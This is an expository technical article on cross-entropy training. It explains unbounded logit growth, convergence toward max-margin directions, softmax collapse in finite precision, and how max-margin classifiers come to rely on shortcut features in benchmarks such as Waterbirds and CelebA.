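# Margin maximization and logit growth when cross-entropy training meets shortcut features

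## Logits, margins and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers learn by minimizing a loss called cross-entropy. The training algorithm, gradient descent, changes the network's parameters step by step to reduce this loss on a set of labelled examples. If training continues long after the network fits those examples perfectly, its raw output scores tend to keep growing, even though there are no training mistakes left to correct. The network also often ends up relying on an incidental feature of the data, such as the background of a photograph, when the object in the foreground would have been enough. Both effects are related to implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to arrive at one particular solution among the many that fit the data, even though no term in the loss favors that solution.

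### From logits to confidence

For each input, a classifier with k classes computes k real numbers f_1, …, f_k, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_k))

If the true class is y, the cross-entropy loss on that example is −log p_y. The loss is close to zero when the softmax puts nearly all the probability on the right class, and it grows without bound as p_y goes to zero. Standard training minimizes the average loss over the training set, a procedure called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

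Confidence is the largest of the k softmax probabilities. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that people treat it as the probability that the predicted class is correct. A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave accurate probabilities on two-class tasks, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the confidence of networks at that time did not accurately reflect the probability of being correct.

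Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 100 to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. With two classes there is a single gap, so one number f(x) can replace the pair: the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1. The probability of class +1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))). With labels y equal to +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y times f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Cross-entropy becomes a function of the margin alone, the logistic loss:

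loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

| Gap between the two logits | Confidence | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 10.00005 |

Confidence depends only on the size of the logit gap, so it is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. At a gap of 10 it is saturated, and another ten units would add less than 0.00005. The loss on a correct prediction is also tiny by then, but each further unit still divides it by about 2.7. On a wrong prediction, each further unit adds about one to the loss.

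### Scale and direction

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, write the vector of logits as a product of its length and a unit vector. The length is its scale and the unit vector is its direction. Suppose someone multiplies every logit by the same number s > 1. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class does not change. The confidence in that class c is

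p_c = 1 / (exp(−(f_c − f_1)) + … + exp(−(f_c − f_k)))

and every gap f_c − f_j in it is zero or positive. Multiplying by s widens the positive gaps, which shrinks their terms in the sum and raises p_c. (If all the logits tie, nothing happens.) The table already contains an example. Take a two-class network whose gap on some image is 2, and multiply its logits by 2.5 or by 5. The gap becomes 5 or 10, and confidence goes from 0.88 to 0.993 or 0.99995. The three networks agree on every image and have exactly the same accuracy.

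Engineers use this separation in temperature scaling. They divide all the logits of a trained network by one number T, which they choose to make the probabilities on held-out data as accurate as possible. A T above 1 lowers confidence on every input but corrects no errors, because it doesn't change which class the network predicts.

The same split applies to weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes as a neural network with a single neuron and no activation function. Doubling the weight vector w doubles every margin but leaves the decision boundary, the set of points where f(x) = 0, unchanged, so raw margins are not a fair way to compare two boundaries. For a correctly classified example, dividing the margin by the length of w gives the example's distance to the boundary. The max-margin direction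 makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

Such a direction exists only for separable data, meaning training data that some model in the class under consideration labels without error. For linear models, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) defines separability as the existence of a weight vector that gives every example a positive margin. If every margin is positive, multiplying the weights by s > 1 lowers the loss on every example, so no finite scale is best. If even one example is on the wrong side of a fixed boundary, its loss grows roughly in proportion to s, while the loss on the other examples can't fall below zero, so some finite scale is best for that boundary.

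### Shortcut and stable features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the survey that made the term "shortcut" common, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognizes cows on grassland but misses them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognizing the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and then did badly on scans from new hospitals.

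Their toy experiment shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and judging by location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the arrangement changed. All three rules work on a test set from the same source as the training set, so good results there don't show which rule the network learned.

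A shortcut feature correlates with the label in training, but that correlation can weaken or reverse when the model is used. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in both settings. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, formalize this distinction with a family of data distributions across which the relation between shortcut and label varies. They call a stable feature perfect if the label is a deterministic function of it. Other researchers call shortcut features "spurious" and stable features "invariant" or "core".

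The shortcut also divides the data into a majority group, where it agrees with the label, and a minority group, where it contradicts the label. A model that relies on the shortcut can have high average accuracy and still fail on the minority group, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across groups defined by each combination of label and shortcut value.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

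Much of the evidence on this subject comes from two image datasets, which *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists among the widely used benchmarks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and albatrosses, and waterfowl such as mallards, count as waterbirds; all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

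The second dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to decide whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Nobody arranged this correlation; it was in the photographs. *SAGE* (2026) lists the number of training images in every group:

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 |
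| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 |

Waterbirds has two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. CelebA is less symmetrical. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women in its training set are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Gender still shifts the odds of being blond by a factor of about 15, or 2.7 units of logit gap. In the literature, CelebA's minority group is the blond men, although a literal reading of the definition might also include the non-blond women, who are the largest group of all.

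Puli and colleagues point out that the stable feature determines the label in both datasets. The bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the hair determines whether the person is blond. A model therefore doesn't need the shortcut. Suppose it recognizes the birds and outputs +b for a waterbird and −b for a landbird. Every image then has the same margin b, whatever the background, which is called a uniform margin. The loss on each image is log(1 + exp(−b)), which approaches zero as b grows.

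The background alone cannot make the logits grow without limit. A model that outputs +a over water and −a over land is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images and wrong on the other 240. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when a is about 2.94, where its confidence equals its accuracy of 0.95. Raising a to 10 increases the loss to about 0.50, because the model becomes more confident in its errors. The logits can grow without limit only if the network also labels the 240 exceptions correctly, either by recognizing the birds or by memorizing those images.

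Real networks do label the minority examples correctly in training. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other images, and trained it further on Waterbirds and CelebA separately. Training accuracy reached at least 99.9% even in the worst group. On test images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. (The Waterbirds average weights the groups by their share of the training set, so waterbirds on land make up about 1% of it.) A network can evidently fit the training images of waterbirds on land without learning what a waterbird looks like. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same pattern on other tasks, where networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did consistently poorly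 on them afterwards.

The claim that the stable feature fully determines the label is an idealization. In *MaskTune* (2022), Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues found landbirds in Waterbirds labelled "waterbird", and backgrounds that already contained a bird. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous pictures, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The whole difference shouldn't be credited to the labels, because standard training is also sensitive to its settings. Puli and colleagues got 70.8% from it on Waterbirds by tuning the learning rate and weight decay and choosing the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images. CelebA has label errors as well. For the neighbouring attribute "gray hair", *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that 17% of the positive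 labels it checked were wrong, and just under 4% of the negative ones. A network that fits a wrong label has to use something other than the stable feature, so some of the memorizing in these datasets is unavoidable. But label errors don't explain the whole gap between average and worst-group accuracy, because average accuracy on the cleaned Waterbirds was 94.0%, still thirteen points above the worst group.

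Waterbirds and CelebA are better benchmarks than most. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested whether standard training fails on some groups in each benchmark, whether different remedies get different scores, and whether the benchmark ranks remedies similarly to others where the shortcut causes similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA passed all three tests, while a well-known benchmark built on ImageNet backgrounds failed all three. But the scores of 22 training methods on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with their scores on CelebA, so a method's success on one is weak evidence that it will succeed on the other.

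### Two questions

The outputs grow without limit partly because, on separable data, a larger scale always means a smaller loss. Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the direction of the weights meanwhile converges to the max-margin direction. The speeds of this growth and convergence matter a good deal for what a trained network looks like in practice.

Scaling alone leaves every prediction unchanged, so reliance on a shortcut that training did not need must come from the direction the weights take as they grow. Of the two usual explanations for this reliance, one assumes that the stable feature only partly predicts the label, so the shortcut adds real information. The other assumes that the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is simpler to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,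 found that standard training relies on the shortcut even when neither assumption holds. In their tasks, the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, a linear boundary on it is enough, and the shortcut is wrong on some of the training examples.

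## Why the logits never stop growing

A single training example is enough to produce the growth. Take a linear classifier with one weight w and one example with input 1 and label +1, so that the margin is w itself. Use the exponential loss exp(−w), which is easier to solve than the logistic loss and almost equal to it once w is large. Let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, a limit called gradient flow. The weight then changes at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss:

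dw/dt = exp(−w)

Multiplying both sides by exp(w) shows that exp(w) grows at a constant speed of 1. Starting from w = 0, this gives

w(t) = log(1 + t)

The weight never stops growing, but its growth keeps slowing. The margin is 4.6 after 100 units of time, 9.2 after 10,000 and 13.8 after a million. At time t, the loss is 1/(1 + t) and the probability of the wrong class is 1/(2 + t).

With the squared loss (1 − w)²/2, the same calculation gives w(t) = 1 − exp(−t). The weight approaches 1 but never passes it, because going past 1 would raise the loss. With more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient flow on a linear model converges to the one closest to its starting point, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* explains. With cross-entropy on separable data, gradient flow does not converge to any finite weight vector.

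### No finite weights are best

Soudry and colleagues have a short proof of this for any number of examples and weights. Write x_n and y_n for the input and label of example n, and ℓ for the loss as a function of the margin. The total loss is L(w) = Σ ℓ(y_n w·x_n). Since the loss always falls as the margin grows, its slope ℓ′ is negative everywhere. Because the data are separable, some vector w* gives every example a positive margin. Now take the component of the gradient along w*:

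w*·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(y_n w·x_n) × (y_n w*·x_n)

Every term is a negative number times a positive one, so the sum is negative at every finite w. This means the gradient is never zero, so the loss has no minimum or other stationary point at finite weights.

On a smooth loss, gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero. The terms in the sum all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel and each must go to zero. Since the factor y_n w*·x_n is fixed, ℓ′ must go to zero, which happens only as the margin goes to infinity. So every margin and the length of w grow without limit, and the loss tends to zero.

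### Which way the weights grow

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues describes the weights at late times:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it points in the max-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. Either way, it becomes negligible next to log t, so w(t) converges in direction to ŵ.

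As the weight vector w grows, the exponential loss flattens so quickly that almost the whole gradient eventually comes from the examples with the smallest margin, which are called support vectors. Suppose the direction of w settles on a unit vector u, so that w is roughly g times u, with g growing. Example n then contributes to the gradient with weight exp(−g m_n), where m_n is its margin under u. When g is 2, an example with margin 1.5 contributes 37% as much as one with margin 1. When g is 20, it contributes less than 0.005% as much.

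From then on, gradient descent only adds positive multiples of the support vectors' y_n x_n to the weights. Whatever the weights were before is finite, so it matters less and less as the length grows. The limiting direction must therefore be a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. Rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, it satisfies

ŵ = Σ α_n y_n x_n, where α_n ≥ 0, and α_n = 0 for every example whose margin exceeds 1

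These are the optimality (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method that explicitly looks for the shortest w with all margins at least 1. That problem is convex, so a vector that meets the conditions solves it.

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the one-example case. If the support vectors have margins of about log t, their contributions to the gradient are proportional to 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to log t. This argument assumes that the direction of w(t) converges. The full proof shows this by substituting the formula for w(t) into the gradient descent update and showing that the remaining errors have a finite sum.

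### How slowly the direction settles

A model with two examples makes the rates concrete. Both have label +1, and their inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The second feature is weak, so it needs a weight of 10 to produce a margin of 1, and ŵ = (1, 10). Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the two weights evolve independently:

w_1(t) = log(1 + t) and w_2(t) = 10 log(1 + 0.01t)

| Time t | Total loss | Length of w | Angle to the max-margin direction |
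|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.7 | 76° |
| 100 | 0.51 | 8.3 | 28° |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 47 | 5.6° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00010 | 93 | 2.8° |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 139 | 1.9° |

Training error is zero in every row, yet the direction turns by 74 degrees. Most of the turning happens early. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by a factor of 100 and the angle by only a third. At late times w_2 is about 10 log t − 46. The −46 is the remainder ρ from the theorem, left over from the period when the weak feature had barely begun to grow. It never disappears, but it becomes small relative to the length of the weight vector, which grows logarithmically.

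Soudry and colleagues proved that these rates hold for almost every dataset. The loss falls as 1/t, while the distance between the normalized weight vector and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, as does the gap between the smallest normalized margin and the best possible one. They also constructed a simple dataset on which the rates cannot be improved. Halving a distance of 1/log t requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, so halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total.

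These statements concern the limit of long training, but the loss and the length also have simple bounds at every moment. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short derivation for the exponential loss averaged over the examples, with inputs of length at most 1. Let γ be the smallest margin under the unit max-margin vector. The length of the gradient then lies between γL and L. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a speed equal to the square of that length, so 1/L grows at a speed between γ² and 1. Integrating gives

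1 / (1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1 / (1/L(0) + γ²t)

When the inputs have length at most 1, no margin can exceed ‖w‖, so the loss is at least exp(−‖w‖). Together with the upper bound on the loss, this gives ‖w‖ ≥ log(1/L(0) + γ²t).

In Bao's simulations on two small datasets, the weight vector came close to the max-margin direction long before most of its growth in length had happened. The corresponding theorem is much weaker. It guarantees a cosine of only roughly √γ with the max-margin direction, which allows an angle of about 72 degrees when γ = 0.1.

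### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers linear models trained on separable data with a small fixed step size and a loss with an exponential tail, meaning that its slope shrinks like exp(−margin). Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that later techniques extend the result to any fixed step size. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for more than two classes, in which each class has its own weight vector that grows as log t.

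Whether gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction depends on the tail of the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed that, under some technical conditions, it does so for losses whose slopes shrink faster than every inverse power of the margin. This convergence fails for losses with polynomial tails, because examples with large margins keep a share of the gradient. Among the losses they analyzed, the exponential tail gives the fastest convergence with a fixed step size, but the rate is still only 1/log t. Dividing each gradient by its length, so that the steps don't shrink along with the gradients, improves the rate to log t/√t.

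The margin that training maximizes also depends on the optimizer. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, note that Adam, when it uses the whole dataset at every step, maximizes a margin defined by the largest single weight rather than the length of the weight vector.

The models here have no constant term to offset the decision boundary. Adding one in the usual way, as an extra input that always equals 1, makes gradient descent minimize the squared length of the weights plus the square of the constant. The standard support vector machine leaves out the square of the constant, so the two can give different boundaries.

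Rosset, Zhu and Hastie connected these losses to the largest margin more than a decade before the result about gradient descent. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, they studied the w that minimizes the loss plus λ times the squared length of w. As λ shrinks to zero on separable data, the length of this solution goes to infinity and its direction converges to the max-margin direction.

The proof compares two unit vectors whose smallest margins are m_1 and m_2, with m_1 the larger. When both vectors are scaled by s, the exponential loss summed over n examples is at most n exp(−s m_1) for the first and at least exp(−s m_2) for the second. The first therefore has the lower loss once s exceeds log n / (m_1 − m_2). For a dataset the size of Waterbirds, log n is about 8.5, so if the smallest margins differ by 0.1, a scale of 85 is enough. Since the optimal length goes to infinity as λ goes to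 zero, any direction with less than the largest margin eventually has a higher loss than the maximum-margin direction.

This theorem describes the exact minimum of a penalized problem and involves no training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues derived the same direction from the dynamics of gradient descent, without a penalty. They also stress that for a fixed λ above zero, the penalized minimum is generally not the max-margin solution.

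### Growth in trained networks

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network without regularization on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the length of its last layer of weights:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 10.4% |
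| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% |

Doubling the length took 80 times as many epochs (passes through the training set), which is roughly what logarithmic growth predicts, although the increments are uneven. The weights kept growing after the training error had reached zero. Validation error hardly changed after epoch 400, so the table is better evidence that the weights keep growing than that late changes in their direction are useful.

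Wei and colleagues trained a WRN-40-2, a residual network with 40 layers, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the mean length of the logit vector at each epoch. They plotted it for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that belong to none of the ten classes. The mean length rose for both sets during training. The loss didn't include any SVHN images, but the network processes every image with the same weights, so weights that produce longer logit vectors on the training images can do the same on unfamiliar ones.

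The length of a logit vector is an imperfect measure of confidence, because adding a constant to every logit can lengthen the vector without changing any probability. A more direct check is to measure how much of each training step only scales up the logits. In a network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same factor above 1 has this effect. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) compared the direction of each update with the direction of this scaling in small networks that learned to add numbers modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the two directions became strongly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Most of the late training in those layers made the logits larger without changing the predictions.

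### What halts the growth

In practice the logits stay finite, and the most common reason is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the one-example model with a penalty of (λ/2)w², growth stops where exp(−w) = λw, which is at a margin of about 5.8 for λ = 0.0005. A penalty ten times weaker raises the stopping point only to 7.8. Confidence is already 0.997 at a margin of 5.8. In their main experiments, with the same network and training data, Wei and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and networks trained this way with ordinary cross-entropy were still overconfident.

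With Adam, the point where the margin stops growing depends on ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size plus ε, so the steps stay large as the gradients shrink, until the gradients are about as small as ε. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated that with weight decay the margin should then level off near log(1/ε). They tested this on a small transformer (the network design behind language models) that learned addition modulo 31. For ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, and the margins ended at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8. In a related test without weight decay, the margins rose past these values and kept growing. Even at the lowest of these plateaus, the wrong classes have a total probability of about two in a hundred million.

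Early stopping ends the growth, but because the margin grows as log t, stopping ten times sooner lowers it by only about 2.3. Wu and colleagues showed that early stopping resembles a penalty on the squared length of the weights. They compared the weights along gradient descent's path with the solutions for different penalty strengths, and found that the lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and the directions by at most 45 degrees. In a simulation with 2,000 features, 1,000 examples and noisy labels, the loss and error rate on new data were low at a well-chosen stopping time and rose once the model began to fit every training label. However, their guarantees use a stopping time that depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

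Label noise stops the growth only if the model cannot fit it. If 5% of otherwise identical examples have the wrong label, the best logit gap is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, as for the background-only Waterbirds model. But a large model can often use other details to tell the mislabelled examples apart. Wu and colleagues explain why linear models can fit such labels. If there are at least as many weights as examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·x_n = y_n have a solution for any labels. That solution gives every example a margin of 1, including the mislabelled ones, so the training data are separable and the weights grow without limit.

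Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a lower one. With two classes and a target of 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, confirm that this prevents the correct logit from growing without limit, but in their experiments it also made the training loss unstable in a different way.

The last limit comes from computer arithmetic. The usual code for cross-entropy computes 1 + exp(−margin), and the computer stores the result with a limited number of digits. According to Barron and colleagues, the sum rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format), 16.6 in the standard 32-bit format and 36.7 in the 64-bit format. Beyond that margin, the computed loss and the gradient on the correct logit are both exactly zero, which Prieto and colleagues named "softmax collapse". In the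 one-example model, the margin reaches the 16-bit threshold after about 240 units of time and the 32-bit threshold after about 16 million.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the collapse affects learning. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted, at every epoch, the fraction of training examples on which the softmax sum had rounded to 1. Accuracy on unseen problems stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic, and with the smallest training set it began before the network had made any progress on unseen problems. When they deliberately set the gradient on the correct class to zero, learning stopped in much the same way.

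Rounding does not reliably stop the growth, because it removes the gradient on the correct class but not those on the wrong classes, so the gradients over all classes no longer add up to zero. Liu and colleagues showed that this imbalance can make the average of the last layer's weight vectors and the average of its inputs reinforce each other and grow exponentially, far faster than log t. Eventually some examples drop back below the threshold, their gradients reappear, and Adam takes a huge step that raises the loss to the level of random guessing. Such spikes occurred in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four kinds of network, but not with a ResNet-18, whose remaining error shrank too quickly for the feedback to build up. Barron and colleagues removed the spikes by rewriting the formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. They note that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard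 large-scale training.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters and found that about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable phrases such as web addresses. Computing the loss in 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic did not slow the logit growth. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 with the 64-bit loss and 183 with the 32-bit loss. They attribute the growth to the very uneven frequencies of words, which push the logits in a shared direction even without rounding errors. A shared shift cancels in the softmax, so a higher mean logit does not by itself make the model more confident.

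## Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

A linear classifier trained on separable data will eventually rely on the shortcut if the max-margin direction does. In the simplest dataset with a shortcut, the max-margin direction does not rely on it. Nagarajan and colleagues start from this dataset, which has one stable feature, equal to the label, and one shortcut feature, which is +B or −B and usually has the same sign as the label. The only possible inputs are the four points {−1, +1} × {−B, +B}, much like the four groups in Waterbirds.

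Multiplying each input by its label turns every majority example into (1, B) and every minority example into (1, −B), where the first coordinate is the stable feature and the second is the shortcut. If the weights on these features are a and b, the two margins are a + Bb and a − Bb. Their average is a, so a must be at least 1 if both margins are. The shortest weight vector that makes both margins at least 1 is therefore (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut.

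The strength of the correlation makes no difference, as long as each group has at least one example, because a thousand copies of an example impose the same condition as one. (Gradient descent that stops after a finite time does leave some weight on the shortcut here, an effect that Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew.)

But max-margin classifiers fitted to images of handwritten digits with an added shortcut did rely on the shortcut. The four points leave out the fact that real examples differ in how easy they are to classify by the stable feature.

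### A two-point example

Suppose the stable feature measures how clearly a photograph shows the bird. After multiplication by the label, a clear photograph has a stable value of 1, and one in which reeds hide most of the bird has a value of 0.2. The training set contains a hard majority example, (0.2, 1), and an easy minority example, (1, −1). The weights (a, b) must satisfy

0.2a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1

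Adding the two conditions gives 1.2a ≥ 2, so a is at least 5/3. The shortest solution is (5/3, 2/3), which gives both examples a margin of exactly 1. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hard majority example a margin of 1.

| Weights (stable, shortcut) | Squared length | Margin on the majority example | Margin on the minority example | Margin on a new example (0.2, −1) |
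|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 25 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| (5/3, 2/3) | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.33 |

The shortcut raises the margin of the hard majority example with little weight. It lowers the margin of the minority example, but that example is easy, so a little more weight on the stable feature makes up for the loss. The smallest margin, measured as distance to the decision boundary, rises from 0.2 to 0.56.

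The last column shows the result for a new photograph that is both hard and in the minority group, (0.2, −1). Its margin is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the max-margin classifier gets it wrong, and with more confidence as the weights grow. The classifier also gets every other minority example with a stable value below 0.4 wrong, although the stable feature alone would have classified them all correctly.

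If the training set had included that hard minority photograph, the conditions 0.2a + b ≥ 1 and 0.2a − b ≥ 1 would have forced a to be at least 5. The max-margin solution would have gone back to (5, 0), so a single example would have been enough to remove the shortcut. But small groups are less likely to contain rare examples. If one photograph in a thousand is this hard, a majority group of 4,555 images, as in Waterbirds, has a 99% chance of containing at least one, compared with 21% for a minority group of 240. The correlation therefore matters because it affects which examples are missing from the training set.

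### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem about linear classifiers with any number of stable features. Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that uses only stable features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let w_min be the shortest one that does so for the minority examples alone. It has fewer conditions to meet, so it is usually shorter. They call the gap between the two lengths geometric skew. Write κ for the ratio ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and w_s for the weight that the max-margin classifier puts on a shortcut with values ±1. In its informal version, the theorem is

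1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1

The lower bound comes from doubling w_min and adding a shortcut weight of 1. The minority examples get at least 2 from the stable features and lose 1 to the shortcut, so their margin is at least 1. The majority examples get 1 from the shortcut, so their margin is also at least 1, provided w_min puts none of them on the wrong side. Adding that condition hardly changed the length of w_min in the experiments. The max-margin solution cannot be longer than the combined vector, whose squared length is 4‖w_min‖² + 1.

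Suppose the max-margin solution has a shortcut weight w_s below 1. The shortcut then adds at most w_s to any margin, so the stable features must supply at least 1 − w_s on every example, and their weights must have length at least (1 − w_s)‖w_all‖. If w_min is much shorter than w_all, a small w_s would make the weight vector too long to be the max-margin solution.

The upper bound comes from the minority group, where the stable features must contribute 1 + w_s to overcome the shortcut. Their weights must therefore have length at least (1 + w_s)‖w_min‖. The whole solution cannot be longer than w_all, because w_all already fits the data.

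In the two-point example, w_min has length 1 and w_all has length 5, so κ is 0.2. The theorem places the shortcut weight between 0.11 and 4, and the actual value is 0.67. The bounds are loose, and the lower one is uninformative once κ exceeds 1/4, but they behave correctly at the extremes. When the minority group is tiny and κ is close to 0, the shortcut weight is at least about 1. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a majority example's margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. When the two groups are equally hard to fit, κ is 1 and the shortcut weight is 0, as in the four-point dataset.

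The full statement adds a small term under the square root, which shrinks as the shortcut's values grow. The lower bound also requires the minority group's vector to be less than about half as long as the majority group's.

### Evidence from handwritten digits

To test the argument, Nagarajan and colleagues used MNIST images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the training data, and appended one number, +100 or −100, as the shortcut. Its magnitude was about a tenth of the feature vector's norm. They varied how often the shortcut matched the label in training, from half of the examples to all of them, but in testing it never matched. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the correlation in training rose. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10.

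They also measured the length of the max-margin vector without the shortcut and found that it grew with the number of training examples. The theorem relies on this growth, because it means that fitting a small minority group takes a shorter vector than fitting the whole dataset. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, as in the calculation with the hidden birds.

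They restricted the theorem to what they call easy-to-learn tasks, to rule out more obvious reasons for relying on a shortcut. In these tasks, the stable features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The shortcut is independent of the stable features among examples with the same label, takes only two values in training, and has its own coordinate.

Dropping any of these conditions allows another kind of failure. For instance, suppose the stable feature and the shortcut always add up to +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The stable feature could still separate the classes alone, but the max-margin classifier gives the two features equal weight. Or suppose there are many independent shortcuts, each agreeing with the label only slightly more often than not. With enough of them, their sum has the right sign on every training example, so training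 has no minority group that would reduce the classifier's reliance on them. The ratio of their total weight to the stable feature's weight then grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of shortcuts.

A positive shortcut weight does not always cause errors. In the two-point example, clear photographs of minority birds still get a positive margin. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to the theorem with an example of a linear classifier that puts some weight on the shortcut and still reaches 100% test accuracy. They therefore ask when the shortcut outweighs the stable feature.

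### How noise lets a classifier memorize exceptions

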